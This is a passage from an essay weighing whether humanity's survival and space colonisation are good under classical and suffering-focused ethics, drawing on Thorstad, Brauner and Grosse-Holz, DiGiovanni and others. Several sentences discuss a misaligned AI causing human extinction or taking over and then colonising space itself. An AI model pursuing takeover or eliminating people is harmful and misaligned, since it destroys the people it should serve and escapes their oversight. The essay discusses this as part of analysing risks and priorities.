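Growth makes the result more sensitive to later risk. The value of a civilisation that spreads in every direction at a steady speed might grow with the cube of time, but even then the cut would be worth only about 60*v* if the risk is 20% per century. At the same risk but with no growth in value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths of one century's value.

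The best escape is what Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth about 20,000*v*. If the 20% risk lasts ten centuries, the value drops to about 2,700*v*.

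Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Space colonisation gives it some support, because a disaster on one planet need not reach the others. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about 1 in 10 million. But a hostile AI or an interstellar war could spread from one settlement to the next, and those may be the greatest dangers.

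The hypothesis can determine the result of a person's calculation even if she thinks it is probably false. If she gives the one-century version a 1% chance and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20%, the cut is worth about 200*v* on average, and nearly all of that comes from the 1%. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against someone who is almost certain that the danger will continue, or who refuses to decide such questions on the basis of small probabilities.

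### Who might come if humanity does not

So far, A has had a value of zero, but if humanity dies out, aliens or a new species on Earth might colonise space instead. Someone who thinks human colonisation would be bad then has to compare it with colonisation by aliens or the new species.

Anthony DiGiovanni has stated when she should still favour human colonisation. Let *p* be the chance that others colonise the universe if we don't, and suppose that their colonisation would be *x* times as bad as ours. Leaving the universe to them is then *p* × *x* times as bad as colonising it ourselves, so she should favour human colonisation only if *x* is greater than 1 ÷ *p*. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that *p* is about 0.3, so the others' colonisation would have to be more than about 3.3 times as bad as ours.

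The required factor rises further if the others come late and find less to settle. Delay hardly matters for a new species on Earth, which would lose very little territory even if it came 50 million years later. It matters more for aliens who won't arrive for billions of years.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilisations to do worse than ours by our standards, because our values partly depend on human culture and the human brain. But a civilisation with alien values would also have less reason to create either the happiness or the suffering that we care about. The paper's model includes both effects. Suppose, for illustration, that other civilisations produce half as much happiness and suffering combined as human colonisers would, and that their ratio of happiness to suffering is half as high. With *p* at 0.3, a universe without human colonisation is worth +1.6 at *w* = 1 and −20 at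 *w* = 20, instead of zero.

The value of the first shift, from A to colonisation, therefore changes from +0.0017 to +0.0015 for the classical utilitarian and from −0.0067 to −0.0047 for the other person. Pessimists have to revise their view more than optimists, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue, but on these numbers the pessimist still prefers that nobody colonises.

We have only one technological species to judge from. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. They have also committed genocide and built factory farms. DiGiovanni finds no strong reason in this record to believe that other colonisers would be more than 1 ÷ *p* times as bad.

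The calculation changes if a misaligned AI causes the extinction, since such an AI would probably colonise space itself. With *p* close to 1, a pessimist should prefer human colonisation if the AI would be even slightly worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think colonisers with human-inspired values would be better on almost every moral view, which would give pessimists a strong reason to work on AI alignment. DiGiovanni tentatively thinks an unaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If so, preventing this kind of extinction would be slightly bad by a pessimist's standards, but alignment work could still be good if it made the AI treat other minds less cruelly.

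### Suffering that only colonisers could relieve

A person who cares mainly about suffering might still want our descendants to colonise space if they would relieve suffering that already exists there. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's favourable estimate rests on their guess that the ratio of altruistic to malicious effort will be 40 to 1.

In the five-future example, futures with colonisation contain 4.388 units of suffering on average. For someone with a *w* of 20 to break even, colonisers would have to relieve about 3.3 units elsewhere, or three-quarters of what their own civilisation contains. That is demanding, because the suffering has to exist within reach, the colonisers have to recognise it, and enough of them have to care about it.

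The beings in need of help might be animals on other planets, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected benefit comes from things nobody has thought of yet. They mention the possibility that our universe is a simulation whose inhabitants could affect the world outside it, or that basic physical processes have morally important experiences. Tomasik doubts that discovering such experiences would help, because future people who came to care about them might try to make them more vivid, while he would want there to be fewer of them.

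The philosopher David Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could end wild-animal suffering on Earth, so a negative utilitarian should not assume that human extinction would be good. But humans or their successors could also spread wildlife to other planets. DiGiovanni points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of wildlife on a million Earth-sized planets adds as much expected wild-animal suffering as the Earth has now. People who want to help wild animals therefore have reason to care both about whether humans settle space and about whether settlers bring wildlife with them.

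### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Someone unsure whether colonisation would be good might prefer to keep humanity alive and let wiser people decide later. Extinction removes that choice, so survival has some *option value*. This argument appeals to people with very different moral views, because almost everyone expects to learn more.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that the option has value but find that it is small. Our descendants would need to understand the question better than we do, have good enough values to act on the answer, and give up the profits of expansion. They would also have to stop everyone else from expanding, since a single group with self-copying probes could start colonisation. Slightly better judgement would not help if they still failed to meet these conditions.

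The people most likely to call off a bad future are also the least likely to create one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with an invented example in which we don't know whether reflection would lead us to a suffering-focused view or a balanced one, or whether good or indifferent agents will control the future. They assume all four combinations are equally likely.

| Right view, and who is in control | Colonisation goes ahead regardless | Good agents can call it off |
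|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused, indifferent agents | −100 | −100 |
| Suffering-focused, good agents | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced, indifferent agents | −5 | −5 |
| Balanced, good agents | +100 | +100 |
| Average | −3.75 | −1.25 |

The option adds 2.5 units, but the average is still negative. If someone could reliably stop colonisation in all three bad cases, the average would be +25.

In a separate model, they assume a 90% chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and +0.9, and get an option value of 0.07. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on zero, an option that always worked would be worth about 0.22, so their figure is roughly a third of the maximum.

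In the five-future example, the people in B might decide not to colonise if they became convinced that it was wrong. That would save the person with a *w* of 20 only 0.84 of the 33.331 units she expects to lose. Nearly all the rest of her expected loss comes from C and E, whose rulers are indifferent or cruel. Option value is larger for someone whose doubts are mainly about morality, and who trusts future people to resolve them well, than for someone who doubts that future people will be decent.

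### Survival, quality and the worst outcomes

People who try to improve the very long-term future mostly choose among three priorities: keeping humanity alive, making the future better if humanity survives, and preventing s-risks.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour devoting a large share of effort to survival, because the work is urgent and its effects should last. We know of specific dangers this century, such as engineered pandemics, and have reasonable ideas for reducing them. The effect of preventing extinction lasts as long as humanity does, whereas improvements in values may be lost within a few generations.

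They add that the same work often prevents disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people without killing everyone. Such a disaster could leave the survivors with worse values, or racing each other to build dangerous technology. By their rough estimate, preventing these disasters has about half as much long-term impact as preventing extinction. This is one of their better arguments for suffering-focused readers. The argument applies less to AI, because a takeover by a misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to leave survivors who rebuild. It also doesn't show that work on extinction is the best way to prevent smaller disasters, which people could target directly.

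Others doubt that the benefits of survival work are as large as its supporters claim. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines three common errors in calculating these benefits and finds that correcting them lowers the estimates substantially. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers people who have no idea whether the long-term future will be good or bad on balance. It argues that, if their ignorance is deep enough, they should expect preventing extinction to do less good than giving to certain global health charities.

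The case for improving the future instead rests on how much surviving futures differ in value. Bostrom proposed the "maxipok" rule of thumb, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects that assumption, partly because different groups may divide the universe's resources and use them very differently. Surviving futures also differ widely in the five-future example, where B and D both count as survival but D is worth 1,000 times as much.

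Forethought argues that particular values and institutions might become locked in this century. If so, people who influence those values could have effects as lasting as those of preventing extinction. This is a response to the common objection that nothing else people do now will still matter in a million years. A weakness of this approach is that people may not be able to predict the direction of their influence. Someone who tries to make D more likely might produce a civilisation devoted to the wrong kind of happiness, or one that attracts threats.

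*The Future Might Not Be So Great* recommends moving resources from extinction risks to what it calls "quality risks". Work on quality risks includes some kinds of AI safety, research on digital minds, and efforts to get people to care about more kinds of beings. Much of this would also help the workers in C, so both classical utilitarians and suffering-focused people can support it.

For the third priority, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that avoiding terrible futures may be easier than achieving wonderful ones, because a safeguard need only rule out one class of disasters. In AI research, this means studying the worst ways a system could fail and making them less likely, even if nobody can yet guarantee that the system will do what people want. In 2016, the Center also argued that few people were doing such work, partly because thinking about vast suffering is depressing, so the best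 opportunities were probably still open. This argument weakens as more people join.

The possible gains are also limited, and the limit matters more on some views than on others. In the example, a classical utilitarian would gain 1 unit if E became impossible, about 1.1 more if every C became a B, and 10 if D's chance doubled at B's expense. A person with a *w* of 20 would gain 20, 22 and 10 from the same changes. So the classical utilitarian has reason to work on s-risks only if they are considerably easier to reduce than D is to promote, while the other person can accept much worse odds of success at reducing them.

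A donor doesn't have to give everything to one priority. Brauner and Grosse-Holz want people to work on a mix of all three, each where they have an advantage. They accept that strongly suffering-focused people will usually do more good by working on quality or s-risks than on survival.

### Why pessimists don't try to bring about extinction

If colonisation is bad at *w* = 20, the table of shifts seems to imply that moving probability back to A would be good. Suffering-focused writers generally reject any attempt to do this. The most obvious reason is that killing people is wrong, and most moral views that limit what people may do for a good cause would forbid it outright. They also argue that the attempt would be a mistake even for someone who cares only about reducing suffering.

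An attempt might fail and leave a damaged civilisation that later colonises space with less compassion than ours. Even a small chance of this could outweigh the supposed gain. At *w* = 20, moving 0.01 percentage points from colonisation to A gains 0.0067 units, while moving the same amount from A to E loses 2 units. An attempt would therefore gain nothing if it raised the probability of E by just one three-hundredth as much as it lowered the probability of colonisation, and nobody could predict the effects of a global catastrophe that precisely.

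DiGiovanni also warns that if people came to associate concern for suffering with violence, they would stop listening to those who want to protect digital workers or wild animals. Such advocates are few now, and nearly all their influence depends on other people's goodwill.

Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint. A person with a *w* of 20 may later decide that this weight was too high, and extinction is irreversible. If her view allows for trade, she can also do better by cooperating than by fighting over survival, since most people who want humanity to spread through space also want to prevent extreme suffering there. The Center on Long-Term Risk asks people who share its concern not to fight others' efforts to keep humanity alive, but to complement them by working on what could go wrong.

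Declining to work on survival is different from working against it. Tomasik no longer supports efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI, and tells negative utilitarians to concentrate on projects that more clearly reduce suffering. Lukas Gloor, another suffering-focused researcher, also finds most survival work unpromising by his standards but makes an exception for AI alignment. Pearce thinks it isn't "ethically fruitful" to contemplate destroying civilisation, because our descendants may be responsible for helping far more suffering beings than we know about.
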